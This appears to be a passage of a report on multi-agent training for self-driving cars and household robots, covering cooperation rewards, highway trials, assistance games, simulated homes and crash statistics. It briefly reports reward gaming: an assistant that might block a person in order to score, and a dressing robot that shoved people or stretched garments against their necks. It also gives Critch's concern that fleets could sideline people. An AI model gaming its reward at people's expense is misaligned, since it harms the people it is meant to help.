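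Replay can't test negotiation, because replayed drivers don't respond to the tested car. On the narrow street, a replayed driver who paused for three seconds sets off again after three seconds, whether or not the tested car has passed. Nothing the policy does can make that driver wait longer, and a standoff can't last beyond the pause. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues leave open how far their results apply to real roads. Their tests didn't include a live human driver, and neither did those of SPACeR and NOMAD.

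## Do vehicles trained together make traffic as a whole safer?

A car can avoid every collision and still make the road worse for others, because its choices can harm people it never meets. Stop-and-go waves are an example. Suppose traffic is moving at 100 km/h and one driver slows by 5 km/h. The driver behind reacts a moment late and has to slow a little more. If each driver slows by 10% more than the one ahead, the twentieth car back loses 34 km/h and the thirty-second has to stop, even though nobody in the queue has driven badly. Following closely helps a driver by stopping other cars from cutting in, but it delays drivers far behind.

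Merging has the same structure. A car on a main road approaches a slip road where another car needs to join. The car on the main road can hold its speed or slow down to open a gap. The rewards below are illustrative.

| Main-road car | Its own reward | Merging car's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its speed | 10 | 2 |
| Opens a gap | 8 | 9 |

A car trained only on its own reward will hold its speed when another car is merging. But every car sometimes has to merge. If each car merges in half its encounters, cars average 6 points when they all hold their speed and 8.5 when they all open gaps. A single car that holds its speed while the others open gaps averages 9.5, while a single car that opens gaps while the others hold their speed averages 5. Each car therefore does better by holding its speed, whatever the others do, so they all end up with 6.

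### Social value orientation

One remedy is to change the reward. Psychologists describe how people weigh their own gains against other people's with a measure called social value orientation, which they write as an angle φ:

total reward = own reward × cos φ + others' reward × sin φ

At φ = 0° the car counts only its own reward, so holding its speed scores 10 and opening a gap scores 8. At φ = 45° its own reward and the other car's each have a weight of about 0.71. Holding its speed then scores 0.71 × (10 + 2), or about 8.5, and opening a gap scores 0.71 × (8 + 9), or about 12. With these numbers, the car starts to open a gap at about 16°. At −45° the car is competitive and is rewarded for scoring higher than the other car.

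This helps when a small loss for one car prevents a large loss for another, but it does not settle who goes first on the narrow street. If both cars have φ = 45°, both assign the same value to the two ways of getting through and still have no means of choosing between them. Without a convention, each goes with probability 1/68 instead of 1/51, so standoffs become slightly more common.

Human drivers differ in how much they give way, and a car that can tell them apart can plan better. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, built a planner that estimates how much weight each driver gives to others' interests relative to their own, expressed as an angle. It predicts the path the driver would take at various angles and favours the angle whose prediction best matches what the driver does. It then computes a Nash equilibrium for all the cars and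 follows its own part of it. The planner uses reward functions learned from recorded human driving and was not trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning.

The team tested its predictions on 92 recorded merges on US Highway 101. The baseline assumed that other cars keep to their lanes. Modelling the merge as a game between selfish drivers cut the prediction error by 5%, fitting one fixed angle to each driver in each merge cut it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge cut it by 25%. In one example, a driver on the main road first looked selfish, then more cooperative while dropping back to let the other car in, then selfish again. Because the angle can change within seconds, it describes a driver's current behaviour more than their personality, and a car can't rely on a single measurement of it. Better predictions should help to avoid collisions, but the experiment with recorded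 drivers measured only how accurate the predictions were.

### Learning how much to care

In Schwarting's planner, the designer chooses the car's own angle, whereas *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) sets it through training. All the vehicles in the simulated scenes learn at once and share the same networks. Each vehicle is trained on a weighted sum of its own reward and the average reward in its neighbourhood, using the cosine and sine weights above. An inner step uses PPO to improve the driving for the current angles. An outer step then shifts the distribution from which the cars draw their angles to raise the reward of the whole population.

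The table gives the share of vehicles that reached their destinations, in scenes that began with 10 to 40 vehicles.

| Scene | Own reward only | Neighbourhood reward only | Learned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected junction | 60% | 67% | 79% |
| Bottleneck | 72% | 72% | 80% |
| Roundabout | 71% | 66% | 74% |
| Toll gate | 83% | 57% | 86% |
| Car park | 61% | 6% | 65% |

Peng and colleagues also tried rewarding every vehicle with the average reward of all the vehicles in the scene. With this reward, no vehicle reached its destination in any of the five scenes. The team explains that a car can hardly learn from the average because its own actions have so little visible effect on it.

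The gain was largest at the junction, where cars trained on their own reward rushed into the middle, jammed it and crashed. Those trained on the mixture queued and gave way, though they also cut in at times. The gain at the roundabout was smaller than the variation between training runs. Peng and colleagues also report fewer crashes, but they normalise the figures within each scene, so these don't give a crash rate. Even with the best method, a fifth of the vehicles at the junction failed to arrive, so the experiment is useful for comparing rewards but is weak evidence of how safe such cars would be.

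Every vehicle in those scenes was a learner. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, put four automated cars among 18 simulated human drivers on a highway, where a human-driven vehicle was trying to merge or leave. The human drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model and a fixed rule for changing lanes, with settings that made them aggressive, moderate or conservative. A second angle, θ, divided the automated cars' concern for others between each other and human drivers:

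R = r cos φ + (R_AV sin θ + R_HV cos θ) sin φ

Here r is the car's own reward, R_AV is the other automated cars' reward, and R_HV is the human drivers' reward. The cars also had a safety filter, a separate layer that predicted a few steps ahead and replaced any action that would bring the car too close to a collision.

| Simulated human drivers | Runs with a crash, all automated cars altruistic | Runs with a crash, only one altruistic |
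|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.2% | 24.1% |
| Moderate | 0.1% | 17.4% |
| Conservative | 0% | 2.3% |

One of the altruistic cars slowed down to hold back the traffic behind it, while the others accelerated to leave a space. A car could not do this alone, which suggests that the benefit may not appear until a good share of the traffic cooperates. Valiente and colleagues also credit the filter with avoiding imminent collisions like those of an earlier altruistic design, which crashed in 3.1% of runs with aggressive drivers.

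How well their cars performed also depended heavily on the drivers they had trained with. Cars trained among conservative drivers did poorly among aggressive ones, apparently because they had learned to rely on other drivers to make room. Sisask's team found the same problem in Tartu. Training among moderate or mixed drivers worked better. A crash in 0.2% of runs is still one in every 500 merges or exits, and the other drivers in those runs were generated by a formula.

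In a related experiment, *Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles Interacting in a Roundabout* (2023), participants used a driving simulator in which reinforcement learning controlled the automated cars. The researchers assessed how smooth the traffic was and how safe it seemed, and found that human-driven vehicles benefited from the trained cars. However, people may feel safe among such cars without having fewer collisions with them.

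### Taking advantage of a polite car

Human drivers may learn that a certain make of car always gives way, and stop giving way to it. Valiente and colleagues raise this concern about overcautious cars but did not test it. Their simulation could not have shown the effect, because the simulated drivers follow fixed rules and don't learn a car's habits.

Suppose that on the narrow street an automated car yields in 99 meetings out of 100, and drivers know it. A driver who always goes then scores −0.01 on average, while one who always waits scores −0.99, so drivers will always go. Most meetings now pass without a standoff, and the automated car loses a little time. But in one meeting in 100 the automated car goes too and they crash, compared with one in about 2,600 when neither side knew what to expect. Making the car yield more often has therefore made the street more dangerous, because drivers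 rely on it to yield slightly more than they should.

The actual risk is smaller than this because drivers see each other move and can still brake. It is probably greatest where braking comes too late, for example when a pedestrian steps out in front of a car that has failed to detect them. A designer could make it harder to predict when the car will give way, or lower φ when others take advantage. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a car might act more competitively during merges. That would save its passengers time but lose some of the benefit expected from altruism.

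### One hundred cars in Tennessee

Interstate 24, near Nashville, has stop-and-go waves on most working mornings. According to *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023), roadside cameras regularly record several during the rush hour, and the waves cause large swings in speed and higher fuel use. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, whose main partners included the University of California, Berkeley and Vanderbilt University, sent 100 specially equipped cars into this traffic. The cars drove in the morning rush hour for five days, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023). They had level 2 automation, which requires a human driver to supervise. The team tested controllers based on mathematical models and others developed with AI.

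This test did not evaluate multi-agent training, although many automated cars were on the road together. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controllers used in the test, and its subtitle calls the algorithms "single-agent". *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the typical training set-up for a controller designed for this highway. The first car in a simulated line replayed a recorded trip, one learning car followed it, and 24 simulated human drivers followed the learning car. The learning car was the only agent being trained, and its task was to absorb the first car's changes of speed so that the cars behind used less energy.

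The results concern fuel use and traffic flow. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley researchers' account, reports energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars and smaller traffic waves. Smaller waves mean less sudden braking, which ought to reduce rear-end collisions, but five mornings are far too few to show whether it did. This 17-mile part of the highway has about 42 recorded crashes a month, or between one and two a day, so ordinary variation could easily have hidden the difference even if the cars had halved the crash rate.

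### Road signs that learned together

That crash count comes from a second project on the same highway. This project did use multi-agent training, but its agents are road signs. In *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained eight simulated signs together with one shared policy. Since March 2024, the policy has controlled 67 signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24. Every 30 seconds, it sets each sign's speed limit, from 30 to 70 mph, based on the local speed and density of traffic and the limit set for the next sign down the road. The signs can then slow drivers in stages before they reach a queue, which matters because speeds in the waves sometimes change by more than 50 mph.

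A fixed rule prevents the speed limit from dropping by more than 10 mph between one sign and the next, and additional rules correct other unsuitable choices. These additional rules overrode the learned policy in about 2% of decisions over whole days at signs with the usual 70 mph maximum, but in 13.5% during the eastbound rush hour, when the signs are needed most. In a comparison using detailed camera data, the policy correctly warned drivers of slow traffic in 88.6% of cases, compared with 74.4% for the hand-written program it replaced. False warnings were rare with both, at about the same rate.

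The effect on crashes is much less clear. The signs went live in June 2023, and the team compared the year before with the year after. They counted a sign as active when it showed a limit below the maximum. For the earlier year, they worked out when it would have shown one.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Signs active | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 |
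| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the system reduced the crash rate by 26%. They seem to have added the 14% fall in the first row to the 12% rise in the second, reasoning that crashes would have risen everywhere without the signs. The total hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. Crashes in the first row fell from about 220 in one year to 190 in the next, which could well be chance. Secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier incident, fell from about 86 to 43 in a year, which is less likely to be chance.

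Even if the signs did prevent those crashes, their effect can't be attributed to multi-agent training. The hand-written program controlled the signs until March 2024, and the learned policy did so for only the last three and a half months of the year the figures cover. The figures pool both periods, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to change as more data come in. The project does show that agents trained together in simulation can work on a public road for months, with fixed rules to catch their errors.

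### Talking to other cars

The signs coordinate partly because each one receives its neighbour's decision. Vehicles could do the same by radio. On the narrow street, a car that sends "I will wait" solves the problem if the other car receives the message, understands it and relies on it. The sender then has good reason to wait, since the other car is coming through.

Vehicles can also share what they detect, such as a child hidden from one car but visible to another. *Communication and Generalization in Multi-Agent Learning* (Cui, 2025), a dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin, presents Coopernaut, a system in which simulated cars compress their sensor readings into short learned messages. The cars learned to drive with these messages by imitation. Such messages use little bandwidth, but a car without a compatible network cannot interpret them. They could have the same problem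 as the private codes that Hanabi players developed in self-play.

Ordinary language avoids some of this, because its meanings exist before training starts. In Cui's second system, LLM+Debrief, large language models drive simulated cars and send each other written messages, which a person could in principle read too. After each run they discuss how it went and apply the lessons in the next. In some scenes the cars need to warn each other about things another driver can't see, and in others they need to negotiate, such as when merging onto a highway.

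The car keeps moving while a language model writes its message, so Cui also trained smaller models to do the same job faster. The main experiments used 90 runs per scenario for each method. Even a perfect score in 90 runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%, so tests of this size can show that messages help but not that the cars are safe. Cyclists, pedestrians and most existing cars will not send messages, and a car has to cope with them too.

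### Fleets from different makers

Two manufacturers that train their fleets separately face the same problem as the two towns on the hill, whose cars coordinated well with cars from their own town but not with cars from the other. Programs written by language models from different companies did cooperate in Overcooked, but that is only a kitchen game.

None of the following experiments put the policies of two real manufacturers on the same road, though the driving studies come closer to doing so. Peng and colleagues let a simple hand-written program control some of the vehicles, and found that cars trained on the mixed reward coped better with them than cars trained on their own reward. Cui developed L-BRDiv, a method for generating varied training partners, but tested it in small games. In separate simulations of highway merging, a few trained cars improved the flow of traffic around simulated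 human drivers without a central controller.

Courtesy can also put a carmaker at a commercial disadvantage. In the merging example, a maker whose cars open gaps gives its own customers slower journeys, and much of the benefit goes to people in other makers' cars. A rival can set φ to zero and advertise shorter trips. Training with Peng's method can find the angle that suits a whole population, but competitors don't have to adopt it. Requiring them to would take a common standard or a regulator, which could set a minimum level of courtesy much as traffic law already sets rules of priority. A standard for messages would be easier to agree on, because every maker gains when its cars are understood.

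### Does the research mainly bring fleets sooner?

A more general objection is that this kind of research mainly helps companies deploy more machines. Andrew Critch made this argument in 2020, after two years of writing about how AI research could help protect humanity's survival. He rated ten research areas on their contribution to existential safety, meaning the prevention of harm from AI on the scale of human extinction or worse, and gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10. He called the scores entirely subjective. He also distinguished existential safety from ordinary AI safety, which includes the safety of self-driving cars, so the method could still prevent many collisions despite its low score.

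Critch's main reason was that the most likely use of the research is to help companies deploy fleets of rapidly interacting machines, and those fleets might endanger society. He made a partial exception for work on cooperation between competing agents that had trained separately, because it could keep people from being hurt in conflicts between fleets. But he thought even this work could lead to machines cooperating so well with each other that they gradually pushed people aside.

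Valiente's cars learned to slow human drivers down to help another human driver merge. Changing only the second angle, θ, to 90° would reduce the weight on human drivers' rewards to zero while keeping the weight on other automated cars' rewards. The same training could then teach a fleet to hold up human traffic for its own benefit.

Part of the record fits Critch's prediction. Xiaomi has put a policy trained with self-play on the road, and Applied Intuition sells simulation to companies that develop vehicles. But his table classed multi-agent reinforcement learning by the simplest setting it applies to, which he took to be several machines and no people. That description fits plain self-play well, but it fits much less well with policies anchored to human driving or experiments in which agents train to work with unfamiliar people. Some of this work belongs as much to human-robot interaction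 as to multi-agent reinforcement learning. Critch gave human-robot interaction 6 out of 10, partly because it makes researchers think about real people.

Any one safety researcher may also not speed things up much. Critch expected multi-agent learning to be not at all neglected by 2030, and carmakers have strong commercial reasons to pursue it. If so, an extra researcher will hardly change when the fleets arrive, but may still affect whether anyone first tests them with road users they weren't trained with. Getting self-driving cars earlier is harmful only if they are more dangerous than the drivers they replace or bring other problems that cities are not ready for.

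Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 6 out of 10 for educational value, because it lets researchers see directly how hard it is to get many agents to behave well together. In Peng's experiment, for example, the reward that counted everyone equally was the only one under which no car reached its destination.

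## What has multi-agent training achieved for robots in the home?

Multi-agent training has contributed little to the home robots that companies were testing in late 2026, which learn household tasks mainly by imitating people. Researchers have trained robots to work alongside a partner, but mostly in simulated homes. They have often measured how much the robot helps but not whether it is safe to be near.

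### Thirty rented homes

In September 2026 the Californian company Figure tested its humanoid robots in homes they had never entered. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for the tests, according to its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026). Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed 56% of their trials, compared with 9% for a version that had not learned from Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour. A Korean summary, 박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), gives the counts for each task.

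| Task | What counted as success | With the recordings | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 | 7 of 140 |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 | 12 of 140 |
| Making a bed | Pillows in place, duvet pulled up and flat | 94 of 140 | 16 of 140 |

Figure had already trained the robots for these tasks, so only the homes and objects were unfamiliar. It first trained a general model, Helix 2.5, on the recordings, then made three versions and trained each for one task with data from other places.

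A single missed toy fails a whole trial, so the robots were more competent than 56% suggests. If each item were an independent attempt, a 40% success rate for a set of 14 toys would mean about 94% per toy, and the same calculation gives about 89% per towel for sets of four. A rival company, Sunday Robotics, reports that its robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), warns against comparing the two results directly, since Sunday counted single garments and Figure counted whole sets of towels. It also quotes Sunday's co-founder Tony Zhao, who objected that useful work requires reliability as well as the ability to cope with new places.

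Figure's staff in the homes scattered the toys, dropped the towels in a heap and could step in if a robot did something unsafe. Stepping in ended the trial and counted as a failure. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a filmed demonstration in which a person handed the robot the basket, but none of the three tasks required the robot to share the work with anyone. The success rate counts a safety intervention the same as a forgotten toy, so it doesn't show how often a robot came close to hurting someone.

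These robots do learn partly by trial and error. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, about the previous model, describes a controller that handles balance and contact a thousand times a second and that learned in 200,000 parallel simulated environments. This training taught standing and moving, though, and the environments were separate, so the simulated robots never met. Robots can also learn some coordination without multi-agent training. An earlier system, described in Figure's *Helix*, had two robots adjust to each other's movements while working on the same task.

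### A goal that only the person knows

A robot that can clear a table must also work out whether anyone wants it cleared. Researchers describe this problem as an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2014 paper by Fern and colleagues and a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The 2016 paper called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

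An assistance game is a Markov game with two players, a person H and a robot R, who receive the same reward. That reward depends on a goal θ, which the person knows and the robot does not. The two players try to maximise

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ]

where s_t is the state at step t, a_t^H and a_t^R are the two players' actions, and γ discounts later rewards. The person's policy π_H can use θ. The robot's policy π_R can use only what has happened so far, so it has to infer the goal from the person's behaviour while it is already helping.

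Suppose a half-full mug is on the table, and the robot estimates a probability p that the person has finished with it. The scores below are illustrative, and asking a question lowers the score by 0.2 because it interrupts the person.

| Robot's choice | Person has finished | Person has not finished | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the mug | 1 | −5 | 6p − 5 |
| Asks, then does as told | 0.8 | −0.2 | p − 0.2 |
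| Waits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot does best to wait while p is below 20%, ask while it is between 20% and 96%, and clear the mug without asking above 96%. If the person is on the telephone and the penalty for a question is 0.9, asking is never worthwhile, so the robot waits until p reaches 83% and then clears the mug. A designer who sets a high penalty for questions, perhaps because customers find them irritating, therefore gets a robot that acts on weaker evidence.

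The formula has no separate term for safety. As with any other reward, spilling hot tea on someone affects the robot's choices only if R includes it. But the formula does give the robot a reason to hold back when it is unsure, which a policy trained to pursue one fixed goal doesn't have.

A robot and a person who share a reward don't compete as drivers do on a narrow street, but they still need conventions. A person who pushes a mug to the edge of the table may mean "take this" or may only be making room for a newspaper, and the signal works only if person and robot read it the same way. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) treats this as a problem in learning theory and points out that finding the best equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, even when the players' interests coincide. In some games, two learners can still reach it if one changes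 its behaviour more steadily than the other. The paper proposes learning rules with this property for communication games, a special class of assistance game. A household robot that changed its habits slowly would give its owner a similar chance to learn them.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier experiments with assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw's team built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in a version of the video game Minecraft. The assistant tries to help a player build a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. They both gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose one for each mistake.

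PPO, the algorithm behind most of the driving policies described earlier, failed at this. A simulated player needed 203 building actions with a PPO assistant and 200 without one. The assistant's early guesses about the house were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding it only for its own blocks, which made it slightly more active. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

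The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. One part of its network predicts which block belongs at each location, and another predicts what the person will do next. A search procedure like the one in Go programs then uses these predictions to try out possible sequences of moves. With AssistanceZero, the simulated player needed only 158 actions, and the assistant built about 27% of the house.

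The team also compared eight models of the human player as training partners for the assistant. Two learned from reward alone, as agents in self-play do, and were far too good at building. They finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Models that only imitated people were too slow, finishing 18% or less. The best models combined imitation with planning, much as an anchored driving policy combines human recordings with self-play. The most accurate of them finished 44% and needed only 18 recorded games by five people. Assistants trained with the two reward-only models did worst overall when paired with other models. This is evidence against training a home robot by plain self-play, because it produces partners that resemble people so little.

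Sixteen people then each built one house five times. One build was for practice. In the other four, they worked alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained only to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. When a person removed one or two blocks that AssistanceZero had misplaced, it often removed the other misplaced blocks itself.

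The problem is a two-player game, but only the assistant learned during training. The model of the human stayed fixed, which turns the task into an ordinary single-agent problem with hidden information. The study also did not measure physical safety, because the task took place in Minecraft, where the assistant's mistakes can't injure anyone.

### Following a person around the house

*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) is a simulator of furnished homes shared by robots and human figures called avatars. The robot is modeled on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged machine with an arm.

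In the first of their two tasks, the robot must find a walking avatar and follow it from one to two metres away. The robot has a depth camera and always knows the avatar's direction and distance. A policy trained by reinforcement learning found the avatar in 97% of episodes. The robot learned to back away when the avatar came towards it and to make room in narrow passages, which the team presents as evidence of collaborative behaviour.

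The trained robot also collided with the avatar in 51% of episodes. A hand-written program with a map of the house did no better, at 52%. The avatar took the shortest path from one random point to the next, apparently without making way for the robot, so the robot alone had to avoid collisions. Real people usually step aside, which should lower the rate. But an elderly person with a walking frame may not be able to, and any touch from a robot following close behind could cause a fall.

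*Robots Ask the Way* (2026) extends the simulator and deals with part of this problem. The robot looks for one person among several and can ask the others for directions. The simulated people now use a standard avoidance rule under which both sides share the work of steering clear. But with a probability of 25%, they ignore the robot for a whole episode and may walk into it, so the robot can't learn to rely on their cooperation. This is a compromise between freezing and relying too heavily on people to step aside. The right proportion for a real household would have to come from watching real people, and it surely differs between a care home and a home with toddlers.

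### Tidying up with a partner

The second task in Habitat 3.0 does use multi-agent training. The robot and an avatar must move two objects to their proper places, and the robot isn't told which object its partner will take. Puig's team trained robots with different sets of partners, then tested each robot with its own training partners and with a mixed group of ten, about a third of them already used in its training. The table shows how often both objects ended up in the right place.

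| How the robot trained | With its training partners | With the mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Learning together with one partner | 98.5% | 50.9% |
| Learning together with eight partners | 92.2% | 48.5% |
| With one programmed partner | 91.2% | 50.4% |
| With three kinds of programmed partner | 77.8% | 71.8% |

The pattern matches the results from Overcooked. The eight learning partners started from different random numbers but learned to behave too similarly to prepare the robot for anyone else. The three programmed partners differed more usefully, with one always taking the first object, one taking the second and one taking both.

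All these robots had ideal skills, so they never missed a grasp. Unreliable physical skills limit the benefit of knowing which object to fetch. When the team gave the last robot in the table realistic skills for walking, grasping and placing, its success rate with the mixed group fell from 71.8% to 21.4%.

Thirty people then did the same task, steering the avatar with a mouse and keyboard. They needed an average of 1,253 steps alone, 937 with the robot that had learned together with one partner, and 1,015 with the robot that had practised with three kinds of partner. The difference between the two robots was not statistically significant, and every team completed every episode. People guessed what the robot was about to do and changed their plans, or moved out of its way, so the large difference between the robots in simulation almost disappeared.

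Puig and colleagues also counted collisions in this study, making it one of the few household experiments with a safety result from human partners. The robots bumped into the person's avatar in 12% and 13% of episodes, and practising with more varied partners did not reduce the rate. At that rate, a robot that helped to put away 20 objects a day would bump into someone about once a day. People might dodge better in their own kitchens, because walking is easier than steering an avatar by keyboard. The count also doesn't distinguish light brushes from hard blows.

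### Household tasks in ordinary language

People usually ask for help in words, and they may ask for something the robot can only partly do. Meta, which developed Habitat 3.0, also created *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 100,000 household tasks such as "Let's wash the dishes before putting them in shelves." The robot can carry dishes but can't wash them, so it has to leave the washing to the person. Large language models planned the robot's actions by choosing from skills such as exploring a room or picking up an object. None of these planners had learned through multi-agent reinforcement learning.

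The team recruited 129 people to do tasks in the simulator.

| Who did the task | Completed | Average steps | Share done by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 93% | 3,047 | – |
| Two people, one of them steering the robot | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| A person and a robot run by a large model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| A person and a robot run by a smaller model trained for these tasks | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

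Both robots did part of the work but made the job take longer. The smaller model did better partly because it replied faster, so people spent less time waiting for it. In fully simulated tests, two agents with separate planners took 3,295 steps, while one agent working alone took 2,519. When a single planner controlled both agents, they took 2,298. The planners could divide the work well enough if they had information about what the other agent would do, but they had trouble predicting this and often repeated what the other agent had already done.

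A robot sped people up in Habitat 3.0 and slowed them down in PARTNR, but the two experiments differ too much to attribute this to practice with partners alone. The robot in Habitat 3.0 had practised with partners and knew where its two objects were, while the one in PARTNR had to interpret a request and search the house. The language models in PARTNR are also two years old, and the programs that newer models wrote for Overcooked cooperated very well with unfamiliar partners. Repeating the PARTNR experiment with current models would show how much of the gap remains.

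The study's main results cover success and effort, but not collisions or how close the robot came to the person. A robot could therefore improve its score by rushing across the kitchen in front of someone carrying a pan.

### Getting dressed

Robot-assisted dressing is the clearest case of multi-agent training for physical help. The robot has to touch the person, and both have to move. In *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Clegg, Erickson and colleagues (2019) trained a robot and a simulated person at the same time, each with its own neural network, to get the person into a hospital gown or a T-shirt. Both received the same reward, mostly for getting the person's arm through a sleeve.

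Some of the simulated people had weak muscles, some had an elbow that bent only part of the way, and some made involuntary movements. The person's network received these limits as an input, but the robot's network had to infer them from the positions of the person's joints, the force on the robot's gripper, and sensors that can detect a body through cloth at up to 15 centimetres. These hidden limits play the same role as the cars' hidden driving styles in Gigaflow.

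The team began with a reward from earlier work on people dressing themselves. The robot learned to get the job done by stretching the garment against the person's neck or shoving the person with considerable force. Clegg and colleagues then added a penalty for the largest force f on the person at each moment:

r = −½ − ½ tanh( k(f − m) )

The penalty is close to zero for a light touch, reaches one half at a chosen force m and levels off at 1. The constant k determines how sharply it rises.

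When this penalty was weighted heavily from the start, the robot and the person learned to avoid each other, and the arm never got into the sleeve. When it was weighted lightly, they succeeded but touched in unsafe ways. Training them in two stages, with a light weight until they could do the task and then a heavier one to make them gentler, reduced the forces. Safety therefore depended on the order of training as well as on the reward.

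However, the penalty levels off as the robot presses harder. When k(f − m) reaches 2, the penalty is already 0.98, so pressing much harder adds almost nothing. Once a robot has started to hurt someone, that term does little to discourage it from injuring them badly. Gigaflow's collision penalty, by contrast, keeps growing with speed.

In the physical test, a PR2, a research robot with two arms, pulled the sleeve of a gown onto the arm of another humanoid robot. This showed that the policy could handle real cloth. No person took part, so the low forces were found only in simulation. The simulated person had also trained with the robot and shared its reward, so it may have learned to hold out an arm in exactly the way that suited the robot. A real patient may be asleep or pull back because the gripper is cold. Cross-play would be an easy first check for this problem, and safer than starting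 with patients.

The team could slow the robot down after training without a steep loss of performance. This would help in practice because a slower robot hits less hard and gives the person more time to object.

### Why the recipe for driving transfers poorly

Self-play works for driving because the simulators are extremely fast. They can be fast because cars are not supposed to touch, so when the boxes representing two cars overlap, the simulator records a crash and doesn't need to compute what happens next. Helping a person dress requires contact, so Clegg's team had to compute how cloth stretches and slides over an arm. Each step took between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds on one processor core.

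A full training run for dressing had 28 to 60 million steps of a hundredth of a second each, or three to seven days of experience, compared with 9,500 years for Gigaflow. Hardware and software have improved since 2019, and Figure's balance training shows that a robot can now practise on a huge scale in simulation. But balancing on a floor involves much simpler contact than pulling a sleeve over a stiff elbow.

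Habitat 3.0 is faster, at about 1,190 frames a second on one graphics processor, partly because it doesn't simulate touch. When the avatar's hand reaches an object, the program attaches the object to the hand. That is good enough for studying who fetches what, but it can't teach a robot to hand over a cup. In a real handover, the robot and the person both hold the cup for a moment, and the robot has to feel the person take the cup's weight before letting go. Carrying a table together is harder still, because each partner feels every push from the other through the table.

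People's bodies also vary more than cars do. Cars of similar size accelerate, brake and turn in roughly similar ways, and Gigaflow covered most of the differences by changing a few numbers. Clegg and colleagues found that training a policy for one specific impairment greatly improved its performance, which suggests that a single policy would serve many people badly. Habitat 3.0 uses 12 body shapes and one walking motion, while a real household may include people who shuffle or crawl, as well as a dog.

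Habits vary too, and developers need recordings to learn them. Driverless cars film everyone around them as they work, and half an hour of human driving was enough to improve self-play noticeably. Few families would accept being filmed this way in their kitchens, but companies are now collecting household data on a large scale. *RDT2*, a general robot model, learned from more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations that people recorded with a hand-held device. For *Project Go-Big*, Figure announced a partnership with Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 homes, to record people's everyday behaviour. According to 极客公园, Figure's collection grows by about 35 minutes every second, equivalent to about 2,100 people recording at once.

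Most of this material seems to show people doing chores from their own point of view. A robot can learn from it how to fold a towel, but much less about how a person reacts when a robot reaches for the same drawer, because no robot was in the room during the recording. Laidlaw's team recorded half of its games with a human helper present, and a home robot would need similar recordings, such as film of two people cooking or of a nurse dressing a patient. An anchor policy fitted to those recordings could then give the simulated person in training some human habits, as it does for simulated drivers.

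## How do driverless cars in service get on with people?

Waymo's driverless taxis are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same city streets, but they have repeatedly misread the signals that people use to direct traffic. They have driven past school buses that were letting children off and entered freeway lanes that work crews had closed. Nearly all of these incidents ended without a collision, so they hardly affect the crash figures.

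### Crashes per mile

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes crash figures for the miles its cars drive without a human driver. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million of these miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, but leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven much less.

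| Type of crash | Average human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Injury crash between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
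| Injury crash, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

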